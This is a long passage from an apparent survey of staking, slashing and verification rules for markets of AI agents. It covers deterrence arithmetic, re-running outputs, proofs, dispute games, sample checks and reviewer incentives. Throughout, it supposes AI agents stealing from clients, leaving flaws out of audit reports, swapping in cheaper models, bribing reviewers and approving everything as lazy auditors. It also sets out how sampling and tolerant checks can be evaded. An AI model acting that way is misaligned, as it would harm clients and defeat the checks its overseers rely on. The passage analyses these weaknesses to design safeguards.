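An established agent caught cheating loses future work as well as its stake. A newcomer has little future work to lose, so it needs a larger stake to face the same penalty. If deterring a theft takes a $50,000 penalty, an established agent that would lose $30,000 in future profits needs to post only $20,000, while a newcomer with no future profits at risk needs to post the full $50,000. *AME* (2026), a framework for crediting contributors in generative AI markets, has the same trade-off, with even a small stake deterring cheating once enough future income is at risk.

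On this argument, the premium depends on what the agent stands to lose, not on how much the market knows about it. α has completed 500 debugging jobs. If its debugging clients would leave after a proven violation in a security job, α may have more to lose than β and should owe no premium. But Chishti and colleagues record the violation on the security card, so α's debugging income may be safe. In that case, α should post nearly as much collateral as a newcomer.

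Another example is an agent with a thousand expert-checked jobs, 40% of them honest failures. There is almost no uncertainty about this agent, but an underwriter would still want a lot of collateral from it, and a stake designed to sort agents by competence would drive it away. If it has steady income from undemanding clients, though, deterrence might require no more than β. A market that wants all three effects can calculate each stake separately and charge the largest. Multiplying a standard stake by an uncertainty score, as in the illustration above, doesn't reliably achieve any of them.

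### Refusing, checking harder and starting small

The policy engine can also reject α outright. This may well be the best choice for the audit of the $10 million contract, since no stake α could plausibly post would make up for missing a serious flaw.

Closer review addresses doubts about both the agent's honesty and its skill. If it raises the detection gap from 0.4 to 0.8, the stake needed to deter a $20,000 theft falls from $50,000 to $25,000. It also produces better evidence for the agent's card. The market pays for the review but can stop once the agent has a record, whereas a high stake ties up money and provides little information about the agent's skill.

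A client can test an agent before hiring it by sending a task whose answer the client already knows. According to Mittal, such tests separate good agents from bad only if a weak agent would have to spend more on faking a pass than it would gain by being taken for a strong one. Well-designed tests are expensive, so Mittal suggests that an independent party run them once and publish a signed record that anyone can reproduce. Anyone relying on the record then has to trust the tester, or at least rerun some of the tests.

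Small trial jobs can quickly remove most of the uncertainty. If α did ten low-value audits under expert review and passed nine, its number in the illustration would fall from 0.44 to 0.24, close to β's 0.22. Such jobs are informative about skill but much less so about honesty, because an agent that plans to steal from a $10 million contract has good reason to behave honestly on a $200 one.

A cap on job size limits the buyer's loss even when the agent's reputation score is wrong. *AgentValve* warns that a buyer who bases payment decisions directly on a global reputation score may risk an arbitrarily large sum, because the score doesn't limit the loss. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) assigns agents to tiers based on audits and gives each tier a budget ceiling, so agents can't take jobs above their tier. A market could also keep the stake fixed and vary the pay. In Qazi's model,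 every provider posts the same minimum stake, but its rewards depend on whether it is in good standing or in one of several probation tiers.

### Changing the penalty instead of the stake

Agents with different records can post the same stake and still face different penalties. Huang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *TRUST*, use this approach for the people who check AI systems. Their network breaks a model's reasoning into segments and has programs, language models and human experts vote on whether each segment is sound. Each human auditor has a reputation *r* between 0 and 1. After every vote, *r* moves a tenth of the way toward 1 if the auditor agreed with the consensus and a tenth of the way toward 0 otherwise. An auditor who disagrees with the consensus loses part of the stake with probability

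p_min + (p_max − p_min) × (1 − r).

Huang and colleagues first set the minimum at 0.2 and the maximum at 0.5, then raise the minimum to 0.35 because the lower figure violates a condition of their own theorem. At 0.35, an auditor with a perfect reputation faces a 35% chance of a penalty for a wrong vote, and one with the worst reputation faces 50%. A correct vote earns 6 units and a penalty costs 8. For an honest auditor who is wrong 30% of the time, the expected earnings per segment are

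- with the worst reputation, 0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 0.5 × 8 = 3.0
- with a perfect reputation, 0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 0.35 × 8 = 3.36.

(In one passage Huang and colleagues attribute the 3.0 to an auditor with a high reputation, but the formula gives 3.0 for the lowest reputation.) An auditor who always votes wrongly ends up with close to the lowest reputation and loses about 4 units per segment.

Under this rule, newcomers don't have to lock up extra money in advance, and a poor score reduces an honest auditor's earnings by only about a tenth. An auditor who started at zero and was right 70% of the time would reach a reputation of about 0.6 after 20 votes.

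The penalties are also light for auditors who don't do the work. An auditor who flips a coin agrees with the consensus half the time, has an average reputation of about 0.5 and earns roughly 1.3 units per segment. At these settings, even an auditor with the worst reputation makes a profit unless it is wrong more than 60% of the time. The penalties deter an auditor who always votes wrongly, but they don't sort auditors by competence. A good reputation also lowers the expected penalty for a single dishonest vote from 4 units to 2.8, and the vote reduces the auditor's score only from 1 to 0.9.

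Shang and colleagues apply a similar idea to operators that sell AI computation, but they vary the size of the penalty rather than its probability. The market estimates the probability that each operator is a cheat. When it catches an operator cheating, it slashes a base share of the stake plus an extra share proportional to the estimate it held before the detection. A newcomer starts from a fixed estimate, which falls with every clean audit and rises to 100% after being caught cheating. Suppose the base share is 20%, the extra share can reach 50 percentage points, the starting estimate is 20%, and the market is designed to deter anyone who cheats at least a tenth of the time. A newcomer caught cheating would lose 30% of its stake. After ten clean audits, the estimate would be about 8% and the loss 24%. Audits also become more frequent when an operator's output or response times look suspicious.

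### Newcomers without a record

A premium that protects clients can also keep out the agents they would most like to hire. For the $5,000 job, with a standard stake of $20,000 for β, the illustrative rule with the uniform prior would require a newcomer to stake 3.6 times as much, or about $72,000. If the market slashes stakes for failure, a newcomer that fails only 10% of the time would expect to lose $2,700 on the job, so it would decline, though it would accept any stake below $45,000. Under the prior with a 15% average failure rate, the stake would be about $27,000 and the newcomer would expect to earn $1,800.

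It is hard to notice from inside the market that a stake is too high, because the agents it deters leave no record. Their absence also means less competition for established agents. Mittal acknowledges that reputation systems can entrench early movers, and *Delegation Rights* (2026) raises a similar concern about certification. In its model, only agents that can meet the standard cheaply get certified, but a needlessly costly or opaque standard becomes an entry barrier instead of a safety check. If the market slashes stakes only for integrity violations, a good newcomer has less reason to fear losing a large stake, but its operator still has to find the money.

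Another agent could vouch for the newcomer. In the forum thread on the ERC-8004 standard by De Rossi and colleagues, one developer proposed that agents post stakes that rise with the value of the jobs they accept and earn reputation tokens for good work. An established agent could use its tokens to reduce its own collateral or lend them to a newcomer, and it would lose some of them if the newcomer misbehaved. Lending makes sense when the established agent knows something about the newcomer that others in the market don't, for example because both agents have the same operator or have worked together. But the tokens would also be tradable, so an agent could lower its stake by buying reputation it hadn't earned.

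Trial jobs seem to be the better option for most newcomers. If a newcomer succeeded at nine of ten jobs checked by experts, its number would fall from 0.79 to 0.27 and its stake on the $5,000 job from $72,000 to about $25,000, which a good agent would accept. The first client has little reason to pay the experts, because most of the benefit goes to later clients and the agent. A marketplace that earns a commission on every job could pay them instead. It should discount only the part of the stake that reflects doubts about skill, since good results on small jobs don't reduce what the agent could steal on a large one.

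## How a violation is detected and proven

The stake formulas assume that an agent either passes or fails a check. In a working market, someone has to run the check, someone may dispute the result, and a person, committee or program has to decide whether the agent loses its stake.

### A disputed job from delivery to verdict

EigenAI, a service for running language models whose operators post stakes, has one of the more complete published procedures. Alves, Stephens and colleagues (2026), in *EigenAI*, set out these steps:

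1. The client signs a request that fixes the model, the software version, the type of graphics processor (GPU) and the random seed. The operator runs the model and publishes an encrypted copy of the request and the answer, along with a signed receipt.
2. A challenge period begins. Anyone can have a few randomly chosen nodes re-run the job, which is cheap but cannot lead to slashing, or can file a full challenge.
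3. For a full challenge, the system draws a committee, favoring members with larger stakes. Each member decrypts the record inside protected hardware, re-runs the request and compares the two answers byte by byte.
4. If at least two thirds of the committee reproduce the operator's answer, it stands. Otherwise the operator loses stake, and the committee's majority answer replaces the disputed one.
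5. There is no ordinary appeal. If a corrupt committee approved a false answer, the token holders behind the system could agree to split the blockchain and penalize the committee on the new version.

The two-thirds rule protects clients better than operators. If 60% of a committee reproduced the operator's answer and 40% reported a mismatch, the rule as written would slash the operator and then confirm the operator's answer. Alves and colleagues assume that honest participants hold at least two thirds of the stake, but this rules out such an outcome only if the committee is representative of the whole network.

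An operator is penalized for a false answer only if someone files a challenge. Alves and colleagues write that cheating loses money "for any reasonable challenge probability", but they don't estimate that probability. By their formula, if an operator could gain $20,000 by cheating and lose $100,000 if caught, challengers must dispute more than one in six of its false answers to make cheating unprofitable. A client who receives a plausible wrong answer may have no reason to suspect it.

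A market can hold the fee in escrow until the challenge period ends, but this doesn't suit some fast services. In the model that Shang and colleagues use for AI computation, the client pays on delivery, because waiting for a possible re-run would cause the delay that the service is meant to avoid. An operator caught cheating therefore keeps the fee and can lose only its stake.

### Re-running the work

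Comparing answers byte by byte works only if honest runs give identical answers, and with language models they usually don't. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (*DiFR*, 2025) cite a test in which one model received the same input 1,000 times and produced 80 different outputs, even though it always chose the most likely next word. GPUs round sums slightly differently depending on the order in which they add the numbers, and that order changes with server load.

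EigenAI avoids this by fixing the hardware and software. Every output matched in 10,000 runs on two machines with the same type of GPU, but none matched between two different types. During testing, Alves and colleagues also traced some mismatches to faulty memory and dealt with them by turning on error correction. Without error correction, an honest operator with a bad memory chip could lose its stake.

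When operators use different hardware, a verifier can compare answers statistically. Karvonen and colleagues run a trusted copy of the model with the same random seed and measure how far each token (a word or part of a word) departs from the copy's choice. In honest runs, over 98% of tokens match exactly. The method almost always detected a heavily compressed model within 300 tokens, while a subtler form of compression took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. For one model on mixed hardware, the basic version could not reliably detect the smallest changes, such as a slightly higher randomness setting. Because this evidence builds up over many answers, it suits a case against an operator's general conduct better than a dispute over one short job.

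Even a perfect match proves only that the promised model produced this answer from this input. If an operator instructs its agent to leave a security hole out of its report, a re-run with the same instructions will leave it out too. An EigenAI request can include fingerprints of the documents and tool results that the agent used, which reveal later tampering but not whether the material was originally genuine. *AGNT2* (2026), which proposes a blockchain for agents, acknowledges that a re-run alone cannot prove a language model's output wrong, and relies mainly on reputation to deter this kind of fraud.

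### Cryptographic proofs and trusted hardware

A zero-knowledge proof lets an operator show, without revealing the model's internals, that a particular computation produced an answer. In the system described in *NanoZK* (2026), the operator first commits to a fingerprint of its model. If it then runs a cheaper model, it cannot produce a valid proof, so nobody has to repeat the work or trust a committee to detect the switch.

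The drawback is computing time, and estimates of it vary widely. According to *TensorCommitments* (2026), a proof for a large language model takes minutes of computing per query. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that needs 803 seconds for each token a 13-billion-parameter model generates, or about 18 days for a 2,000-token answer.

Trusted hardware is much faster. The processor isolates a program from the rest of the machine and signs a statement identifying the program. Marlin, which runs a network of such machines, explains that the statement contains cryptographic fingerprints of the code and operating system. Anyone can build the published code, compute its fingerprints and compare them with those in the statement. The client has to trust the hardware maker instead of the operator.

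The result proves only that a particular program ran unaltered, although Marlin describes it as proof that the code "ran honestly". The program may still audit poorly or contain an instruction to hide certain findings. Publishing the code makes such an instruction easier to find, though many operators would rather keep their prompts and tools secret.

### Dispute games

A dispute game lets a slow judge, such as a program on a blockchain, settle an argument about a long computation. *Refereed Learning* (2025) traces the idea to work by Feige and others on a weak verifier that questions two competing provers, at least one of which is honest.

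Both sides run the job and record its state at regular checkpoints. They find the first stretch where their starting states match but their ending states differ, divide it into smaller stretches, and repeat until they disagree about a single step. The judge runs only that step. AgentChain works this way, and its developers report in the forum thread on the ERC-8004 standard by De Rossi and colleagues that 11 rounds are enough for a computation of 4 billion steps, because each round cuts the disputed stretch to an eighth of its length.

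*Verde* (2025) applies the method to machine learning. The referee narrows the dispute to one operation in the model's computation. If the two sides disagree about an input to that operation, the referee asks each for a short proof that the input matches an earlier checkpoint, which only the honest side can give. The method requires honest runs to produce identical results, so *Verde* pairs it with a software library that fixes the order of the arithmetic to make results match bit for bit across different types of hardware.

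Both players post stakes. In the games described in *A Secure Sequencer and Data Availability Committee for Rollups (Extended Version)* (2025), the loser forfeits its stake, and the winner gets its own back plus a reward. Each player has a clock, as in chess, usually set to a week on Ethereum, so a dispute can last two weeks. AgentChain gives challengers 24 hours to open a dispute, or up to 48 when the network is busy.

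In a dispute game, one honest challenger can defeat any number of dishonest ones, whereas the honest members of a committee can be outvoted. But the challenger must notice the error and have enough money to take part, and few people would go to that trouble over a $200 job. The game also works only if there is a specific wrong step to find, and there may not be one if the complaint is that an auditor didn't look hard enough.

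### Checking a sample

Checking only some of the work makes an expensive method affordable. *IMMACULATE* (2026) gives the example of an operator that cheats on 10% of requests and a check that catches only 1% of the dishonest answers it examines but never accuses an honest operator. Checking about 3,000 randomly chosen requests gives a 95% chance of catching the operator at least once, however many requests it handles.

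By the same arithmetic, sampling is a poor deterrent to an agent that waits for one valuable job to cheat on, though it works well against an operator that routinely substitutes a cheap model. If the market checks 3,000 of a million answers, an operator that cheats once has a 0.3% chance of having that answer checked and, if it is checked, a 1% chance of failing. Deterring it would take a stake of about 33,000 times the gain.

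### Reviewers and named evaluators

Someone usually has to judge the quality of a security audit or a research report for the client. AgentBond, another system whose developers posted in the ERC-8004 thread, shows its reviewers the original request, the agent's script and the result side by side. Two of the three reviewers must agree before the system either pays the agent and returns its bond or refunds the client and slashes the bond.

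Under ERC-8183, a single evaluator decides, with no appeal. Crapis and colleagues allow the evaluator to be the client or a program that verifies a proof. In the forum discussion, one participant proposed an independent arbitrator who could re-examine the decision.

Two tests described in the thread on Crapis and colleagues' standard show how much can depend on the default rule. In the first, an evaluator gave a delivered job to three AI models. Two confirmed the work and one found the evidence insufficient. Two-thirds agreement was below the evaluator's threshold, so it rejected the job. Under AgentBond's rule, the same votes would have gone in the agent's favor. In the second, an evaluator approved a job that it lacked the confidence to judge. It could not abstain, and on that network it risked being slashed if it let the job expire.

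Reviewers can also examine how an agent reached its answer. Huang and colleagues describe two models that calculate a patient's stroke-risk score. Both get the correct answer, 2, but one confuses the patient's age with his weight and skips a rule. A reviewer who checked only the answers would pass both models, but could spot the faulty one by reading its reasoning, if the written reasoning reflects what the model actually did. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that it may not.

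### Telling cheating from honest failure

A failed check is weak evidence of cheating if most agents are honest. Suppose agents cheat on 50 of 1,000 jobs and, as in the earlier example, cheating agents fail the check half the time and honest ones 10% of the time. Then 25 cheating agents and 95 honest ones fail, so 79% of the agents that fail are honest.

Chishti and colleagues mention two triggers for slashing, poor performance and integrity violations, which make for different contracts. A stake forfeited for poor work is a warranty, and its size should depend on what bad work costs the client, while a stake forfeited for cheating is a fine, and its size should depend on the gain from cheating and the chance that it goes undetected. AgentBond's developers offer a warranty, in which an agent that fails loses its bond to the client. That is a reasonable product if everyone understands that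 losing the bond is not a sign of dishonesty.

Treating failure as dishonesty can encourage dishonesty. For example, an agent might post $50,000 and then realize it cannot finish an audit. If failure forfeits the whole stake, the agent loses $50,000 by admitting this. If it fakes the missing part instead, and the check catches half of such fakes, it loses $25,000 on average. The rule also puts a mark for dishonesty on the agent's reputation card when the agent was only unlucky or lacked the ability, which makes the card less useful to the next client.

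Requiring proof of bad intent is the opposite mistake, because an agent that deliberately left a flaw out of its report can claim to have missed it, and the report would look the same either way. A market could instead define violations by acts that leave evidence, such as sending the client's data to an outside address, running a different model from the one on the receipt, or exploiting a flaw already recorded in the agent's own logs. For ordinary failures, the agent could lose its fee and perhaps pay a small fixed charge. Qazi similarly recommends gradual fees for faults and forgiveness for providers with honest histories, in networks with strong proofs. An agent that hides a flaw and never exploits it would still escape punishment.

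### When no stake is large enough

Better definitions don't help if the check can't distinguish honest agents from cheating ones. Qazi's impossibility result shows that no stake deters a profitable form of cheating that fails a pass-or-fail check no more often than honest work. If cheating fails less often, a larger stake increases the incentive to cheat. For example, suppose a thorough auditor fails 10% of the time because reviewers wrongly reject some of the unusual problems it reports, while a lazy one that merely rewrites a scanner's output fails 8% of the time. With a $50,000 stake, the thorough auditor expects to lose $5,000 and the lazy one $4,000, so the stake gives the lazy auditor an extra advantage of $1,000. A $500,000 stake would give it $10,000.

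Qazi points out that results more detailed than pass or fail, or evidence from outside the system, might still deter such cheating. De Rossi and colleagues' validation registry accepts scores from 0 to 100, so a market could base penalties on those scores. This helps only if cheating changes the pattern of scores.

Large penalties can also push agents from honest work into excessive caution, such as flagging every line of a program as a possible hole. Qazi's rule for a sufficient stake excludes this case by assuming that no action both costs more than honest work and is less likely to fail the check.

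Qazi sorts networks into three classes by where the detection gap comes from (the first is "attestation-backed" in the original):

| Class | Example | Basis of the check | Detection gap | Main deterrent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-backed | File storage | Cryptographic proof that the provider still has the file | Close to the maximum | A modest stake |
| Physically bounded | Wireless coverage | Reports from nearby devices | Depends on the number and position of witnesses | Stake plus reputation |
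| Statistically bounded | AI computation | Samples of the output | Can shrink toward zero | Mostly reputation |

For the physically bounded class, Qazi gives an example in which honest service costs 10 units per period, deterrence requires a penalty of 20, and the largest stake allowed is 10. The other 10 units of penalty must come from the threat of lower future pay. With future income discounted by 5% per period, pay in good standing must exceed pay on probation by about 10.5 units. More witnesses, or witnesses assigned at random, would lower the penalty needed.

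Most AI outputs belong in the statistically bounded class because a request rarely has only one acceptable answer. A check has to tolerate differences among honest answers, and a cheating agent can hide within that tolerance. A more capable agent can also imitate careful work more convincingly. Mathematical proofs that a program can verify are an exception, as is code to the extent that tests cover what the client needs. Fixing the hardware, as EigenAI does, brings checks on which model was used close to the proof-backed class, but checking whether an auditor reported everything it found still requires sampling and judgment.

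### Reviewers with interests of their own

In the forum thread on ERC-8183, a standard by Crapis and colleagues, developers describe two simple frauds. In the first, one person controls both the provider and the evaluator, approves an empty delivery and collects the client's payment. The record looks the same as for any completed job. In the second, a client acting as its own evaluator receives good work, rejects it and takes a refund. A contract can require two different addresses, but it can't verify that different people own them.

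One developer's answer is to draw evaluators at random from a pool, so that the client has no say in who judges the job. Evaluators must post a stake and wait 24 hours to become eligible, and a larger stake raises their chance of selection. A provider that secretly holds 20% of the pool's stake would still judge about one in five of its own jobs. If the draw selects the provider's own address, participants suggest drawing again up to three times, excluding the addresses already drawn. If those draws also fail, they suggest cancelling with a public notice that the pool may be too small.

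Reviewers' stakes need to rise with the stakes of the agents they judge. An agent that faces a $50,000 slash would pay up to $50,000 to avoid it. If two of three reviewers can decide the case, the agent can offer two of them up to $25,000 each. Raising the agent's collateral therefore raises the bribe it would be willing to pay. If the market also penalizes reviewers who disagree with the majority, it will penalize the honest reviewer, because the two bribed reviewers are the majority. A larger panel on appeal would make bribery more expensive, but someone would have to pay for the extra reviewers.

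Lazy auditors may be more common than bribed ones. Huang and colleagues have each auditor submit a sealed vote before anyone reveals theirs, which prevents auditors from copying one another but not from approving everything. If the consensus approves 90% of segments, an auditor that always approves would earn about 5.1 units per segment at the rewards and penalties described earlier. A careful auditor that disagrees with the consensus 30% of the time would earn about 3.3. They also plant segments with known answers, but at these settings about 22% of all segments would have to be planted faults before the careful auditor earned as much as the lazy one.

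Random assignment is less useful when the reviewers are language models, because they may all have the same biases. Huang and colleagues cite research showing that such judges favor longer answers and the output of their own model family, and that the order of the answers affects their verdicts.

### Failures that nobody can trace

When several agents work on a job, a reviewer may establish that it failed without knowing which agent was responsible. Huang and colleagues note that auditors who read a record from start to finish tend to blame the last agent that worked on the answer. Their method, which maps what each agent intended and what it passed on, finds the root cause 70% of the time, compared with 54–63% for standard methods. Slashing based on its verdicts would therefore still often punish the wrong agent.

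Mont, Bettinger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability is Blind*, propose to skip the search for a culprit and penalize the whole group. They consider a marketplace that combines datasets, applications and servers to carry out tasks. Each of these assets has a stake behind it. When a task fails, every asset involved loses a fixed penalty *P*, and when a task succeeds, each regains a smaller amount *R*. An asset that can no longer cover a penalty leaves the market. To hold the failure rate of tasks to a target *F*, the market sets

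R = P × F / (1 − F).

With a target failure rate of 1%, an asset needs 99 successes to make up for one failure. The method works because an unreliable asset is present at every failure it causes, while a reliable asset is present at only some of those failures.

Mont and colleagues simulated 100 assets in groups of four over 10,000 tasks. The average asset caused a failure 4.8% of the time, and each started with a stake worth ten penalties. Without penalties, roughly 10–30% of tasks failed. With penalties, the failure rate after about 4,000 tasks was below 2% in about 95% of the simulations. Of the assets removed, 92.6% were in fact too unreliable. That share rose to 98.6% when assets with more stake left were also more likely to get work.

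Smaller stakes made the penalties much less fair. When assets started with a stake that covered only two penalties, 52.3% of those removed were too unreliable, or 31.3% when the remaining stake also influenced selection. In the second case, more than two thirds of the removed assets had met the standard and had mostly been unlucky in their partners. Tasks failed only about 0.5% of the time, so the success rate alone would not reveal the problem.

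The failure rate also falls more slowly in larger markets. With 1,000 assets, each took part in only 40 of the 10,000 tasks on average, and the failure rate was still around 10% at the end. After 30,000 tasks, it was just under 5%.

The simulation included no attackers and no failures caused by incompatible combinations. Mont and colleagues leave both to later work. Sabotage seems an especially serious risk for agent markets. In a group of four, an agent that deliberately ruins a job pays one penalty but makes the other three members pay one each, so a well-funded operator could use group penalties to drive out its competitors.

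## How slashing is carried out, and where it is in use

Once a market has ruled that an agent cheated, it can take the stake only if the money is still there, so it needs to fix how long the stake stays locked before the job begins. It also needs to set in advance how much of the stake the agent loses and who receives it. Most of the practical experience with such rules comes from blockchains such as Ethereum, where people lock up money for the right to run validators, computers that propose and approve new entries in the ledger. *Automated Penalty Institutions on Staked Blockchain Networks* (Alston, Bugge and Lehr, 2025) compares the rules of the largest such networks and finds that they vary widely and that some networks have no automatic penalties.

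### How long the stake stays locked

An agent that can withdraw its stake the day after delivery risks losing it only if someone detects the cheating before the withdrawal. In the running example of a $20,000 theft, the required stake doubles from $50,000 to $100,000 if half of the failed checks come after the agent has withdrawn its stake. The required stake also doubles when the market checks only half of the jobs.

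Very long lock-ups also weaken the deterrent. Alston and colleagues point out that operators who have to wait too long for their money will treat the stake as an entry fee, because a payment in the distant future is worth little today. If an operator discounts future money by 10% a year, the right to recover $50,000 in ten years is worth about $19,000 today, so that is the most it can lose to slashing.

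Ethereum makes departing validators wait before they can withdraw their stake, so that they cannot attack the network and leave immediately. The delay also prevents a rush to cash out when the currency's price jumps. An agent market could set a different waiting period for each job. A few days may be enough for a translation, because a reader will notice its faults, but an audit may need months, because a flaw that the auditor concealed may stay hidden that long.

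### How much the agent loses

Some networks slash a fixed amount, and others slash a percentage of the stake. These rules are equivalent if everyone posts the same stake, but agent markets would require different stakes for different jobs. A fixed $1,000 fine would be severe on a $200 job and trivial on the audit of the $10 million contract. A percentage scales with the stake, but an operator that posted more than required would also lose more, unless the market calculates the percentage on the required stake.

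Most networks in the survey by Alston and colleagues penalize validators less for being offline than for signing two conflicting versions of the ledger. On networks built with the Cosmos software, a validator that goes offline is typically "jailed" for a while, and one that double-signs is "tombstoned", which bars that identity permanently. The penalties depend on what the validator did, not why, since a software fault can produce the same two signatures as an attack.

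Penalties that grow with repetition work better for honest mistakes than for theft. They spare an operator that has one accident, but an agent planning a single large theft faces only the penalty for a first offence.

After a slash, an operator usually has to restore its stake to the minimum before its validator can rejoin. This keeps the next penalty at full size, as the stake formulas require. A rich operator that is willing to pay repeatedly can still keep rejoining, and even a permanent ban applies only to an account.

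### What an agent can post

Stablecoins, tokens designed to hold the value of a currency such as the dollar, are the simplest form of collateral because the required stake is also in dollars. Many blockchain projects prefer their own token. An operator that holds it has some reason to care about the market's reputation, since a scandal would lower the token's price.

But the price may then fall just when a penalty is due. If an agent posts $50,000 worth of the market's token and the price drops by 40%, the stake is worth only $30,000. At a detection gap of 0.4, a $20,000 theft then costs the agent only $12,000 on average. To keep $50,000 at stake after such a drop, the market would have to ask for about $83,000 at the start. It could instead demand more tokens whenever the price falls, but every operator would then need money at the same time, and those without it would have to stop work.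 An operator could also increase its gain from cheating by betting against the token before committing a theft large enough to move its price.

Computing credits are a third possibility, convenient for operators that buy computing time anyway. Their deterrent value is what the operator would pay to replace them. If an operator bought $50,000 of credits at half price and could do so again, it has only $25,000 at risk. Seized credits are also poor compensation for a client that has no use for them.

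### Who receives the money

Giving the stake to the harmed client seems the obvious choice, but it gives clients a reason to accuse honest agents. Suppose the client receives the whole $50,000 if its complaint succeeds and loses a $5,000 bond if it fails. If reviewers wrongly uphold 10% of complaints against honest agents, a false accusation earns an average of 0.1 × $50,000 − 0.9 × $5,000 = $500. The bond that removes the profit is

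stake × q / (1 − q),

where *q* is the chance that a false complaint succeeds. At 10% this is about $5,600, far less than the matching $50,000 bond in the proposal by Tomašev and colleagues. However, a client can raise *q* by writing vague instructions that almost any result would violate. At 30%, the bond has to be about $21,400.

The market can also limit the payment to the client's proven loss. A client that has lost only a $5,000 fee then has much less to gain from lying. The limit works less well when a customer list is stolen, because the client may have trouble proving what the theft cost.

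A reward for whoever reports a violation encourages people to look for cheating, but a cheating operator can claim it by reporting itself from a second account. If the reward is the whole stake, the operator then loses nothing. If it is a quarter of the stake, the operator loses only three quarters, so the $50,000 stake has to rise to about $66,700 to deter cheating equally well.

Reviewers who receive part of the stake only when they convict have an incentive to convict. Paying them a flat fee, whatever they decide, avoids this. Rewarding the winner is safer in a dispute game, because a program decides who wins. A market that keeps forfeited stakes has the same conflict of interest as these reviewers, and it also writes the rules.

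Destroying a forfeited stake, usually called burning, gives nobody a direct reason to make false accusations, except a competitor that wants to drive the agent out of the market. But it leaves the client without compensation. If the stake is in the market's own token, burning makes the remaining tokens scarcer, so the other holders gain slightly. If it is in stablecoins and the market sends them to an address that nobody controls, the company that issued them keeps the dollars backing them.

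### Sharing stakes among agents that pass

Forfeited money can also go to the agents that passed the check. *BE-CTDE* (Huang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this in simulations where agents learn to cross a grid without blocking one another. Each agent puts up a stake every round. A verifier compares the agents' moves with those their shared policy recommends, and any agent flagged for deviating unusually far loses its stake. The system divides a set share of the forfeited money equally among the unflagged agents and burns the rest. If two of eight agents lose their stakes and the system burns nothing, each of the other six receives a third of a stake. Unflagged agents also earn a reward worth a tenth of a stake.

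The first theorem in *BE-CTDE* gives the condition under which honesty pays in a single round. If the payout for passing is the same for honest and cheating agents, the condition is

detection gap × (stake + payout for passing) > gain from cheating.

The payout adds to the deterrent because an agent that fails the check loses both the payout and its stake. With a payout of $10,000, a $40,000 stake would deter as much as the $50,000 stake in the running example. But the shared part of the payout exists only when other agents lose their stakes. If every agent behaves, a market that had reduced its stakes in expectation of the payout would no longer deter the theft.

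The second theorem is about agents that keep misbehaving whatever the penalty. It assumes that an agent must fund each new stake from its balance, cannot add outside money, and has to leave for good when it can no longer afford a stake. If its chance of being flagged stays above a threshold, the average number of rounds before it has to leave is finite. With eight agents, the threshold is 1/11 if the system burns all the forfeited money and 1/3 if it shares all of it. Sharing raises the threshold because an agent that cheats undetected also collects part of the other agents' forfeited stakes. For an agent that starts with enough money for five stakes and is flagged half the time, the average is at most 11 rounds with burning and at most 20 with sharing.

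The guarantee applies to honest agents as well as cheats. An honest agent with a constant 10% chance of being flagged is above the 1/11 threshold, so under burning it would eventually go broke, although the upper limit on the average time this takes is then 500 rounds. Sharing can keep such an agent solvent if other agents lose stakes often enough.

In the simulations, agents trained with full sharing hit fewer obstacles than agents trained with full burning in all 24 settings. In one setting with 32 agents, the collision rate was 20.4% with burning and 11.6% with sharing. These results are weak evidence about deterrence because the attackers followed fixed disruptive routines and could not respond to penalties. Huang, Lee and colleagues attribute the improvement to a separate feature that gives agents with larger balances more influence over what the group learns. The verifier could flag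 at most two of eight agents per round, so when five were malicious, at least three went unflagged and collected compensation.

The simulations leave out a further problem that a job market would have. If agents profit when their rivals lose stakes, they have a reason to accuse or sabotage those rivals, and an operator with many accounts would collect many shares of the forfeited stakes.

### One stake behind several jobs

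An agent can work on many jobs at once, and its operator would prefer to post one stake for all of them. Suppose a single $50,000 stake backs five jobs, the agent could steal $20,000 on each, and it loses the whole stake if it fails any of the five checks. If the checks are independent, an honest agent loses the stake 41% of the time and one that cheats on every job loses it 97% of the time. Cheating on all five therefore adds about $28,000 in expected slashing and brings in $100,000. Also, if an agent already expects to lose its stake over the first job, the stake no longer deters it from cheating on the other four.

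Blockchain networks have the same problem with restaking, in which money already locked up for one service also backs others. Zhang, Cho and Marmolejo-Cossío (2026), in *Collateral Architecture and Correlated Slashing in Liquid Restaking*, compare dividing the money among commitments with pledging all of it to each one. If one unit of capital backs three commitments in full and all three fail, there are three units of claims against one unit of money. When every commitment has the same chance of being slashed and every pair is equally correlated, their formula is

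variance of total claims = a² × p × (1 − p) × G² × [ρ + (1 − ρ) × H].

Here *a* is the fraction taken in each slash, *p* is the chance of a slash, and *G* is the total amount pledged, counting reused money each time it is pledged. *H* measures how concentrated the pledges are, from 1 when everything backs one commitment down to 1/*n* when it is split evenly over *n* commitments. The correlation ρ (rho) between slashes is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always happen together.

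Dividing a fixed stake among more jobs lowers *H*, but the term in square brackets can't fall below ρ. With a correlation of 0.5, the term is 0.6 for five jobs and still 0.505 for a hundred. Pledging the same money to several jobs raises *G*, which the formula squares. If a $50,000 stake is pledged in full to each of five jobs, *G* is $250,000 and the variance is 25 times as high as with an even split. If each job has a 5% chance of losing everything pledged to it, the standard deviation of the claims is about $8,400 with the even split and $42,200 with the reused stake.

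Zhang and colleagues also simulated investors choosing how much collateral to reuse. In the runs with the strongest common cause of failure, allowing unrestricted reuse multiplied rewards by 2.47 and the average loss in the worst 1% of cases by 3.77. These figures come from synthetic tests and are not estimates for a real network. The losses are the amounts claimed before anyone collects, which can exceed the money available.

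A market that lets one stake back several jobs needs a rule for dividing the stake when claims exceed it. If three clients each have a $50,000 claim on the same $50,000 stake, equal shares give each about $16,700. Paying claims in the order they arrive gives the first client everything and encourages clients to file complaints before they have finished investigating.

EigenLayer, a restaking network, prevents double claims on the same stake with a rule called Unique Stake. Operators divide their stake among services, and each service can slash only the part assigned to it. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* instead sets budget ceilings on the total penalties across all of an AI agent's open contracts, and an agent that delegates work is liable for its sub-agents' violations. The ceilings limit how much an agent can owe, but a market would still have to make sure that the money is available.

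### Many agents built on one model

Agents with separate stakes can still fail together. Zhang and colleagues mention shared software and cloud providers as reasons why validators might do so. Agents may have even more in common, because unrelated operators can build on the same language model. A faulty update to that model could make hundreds of agents leak data at once.

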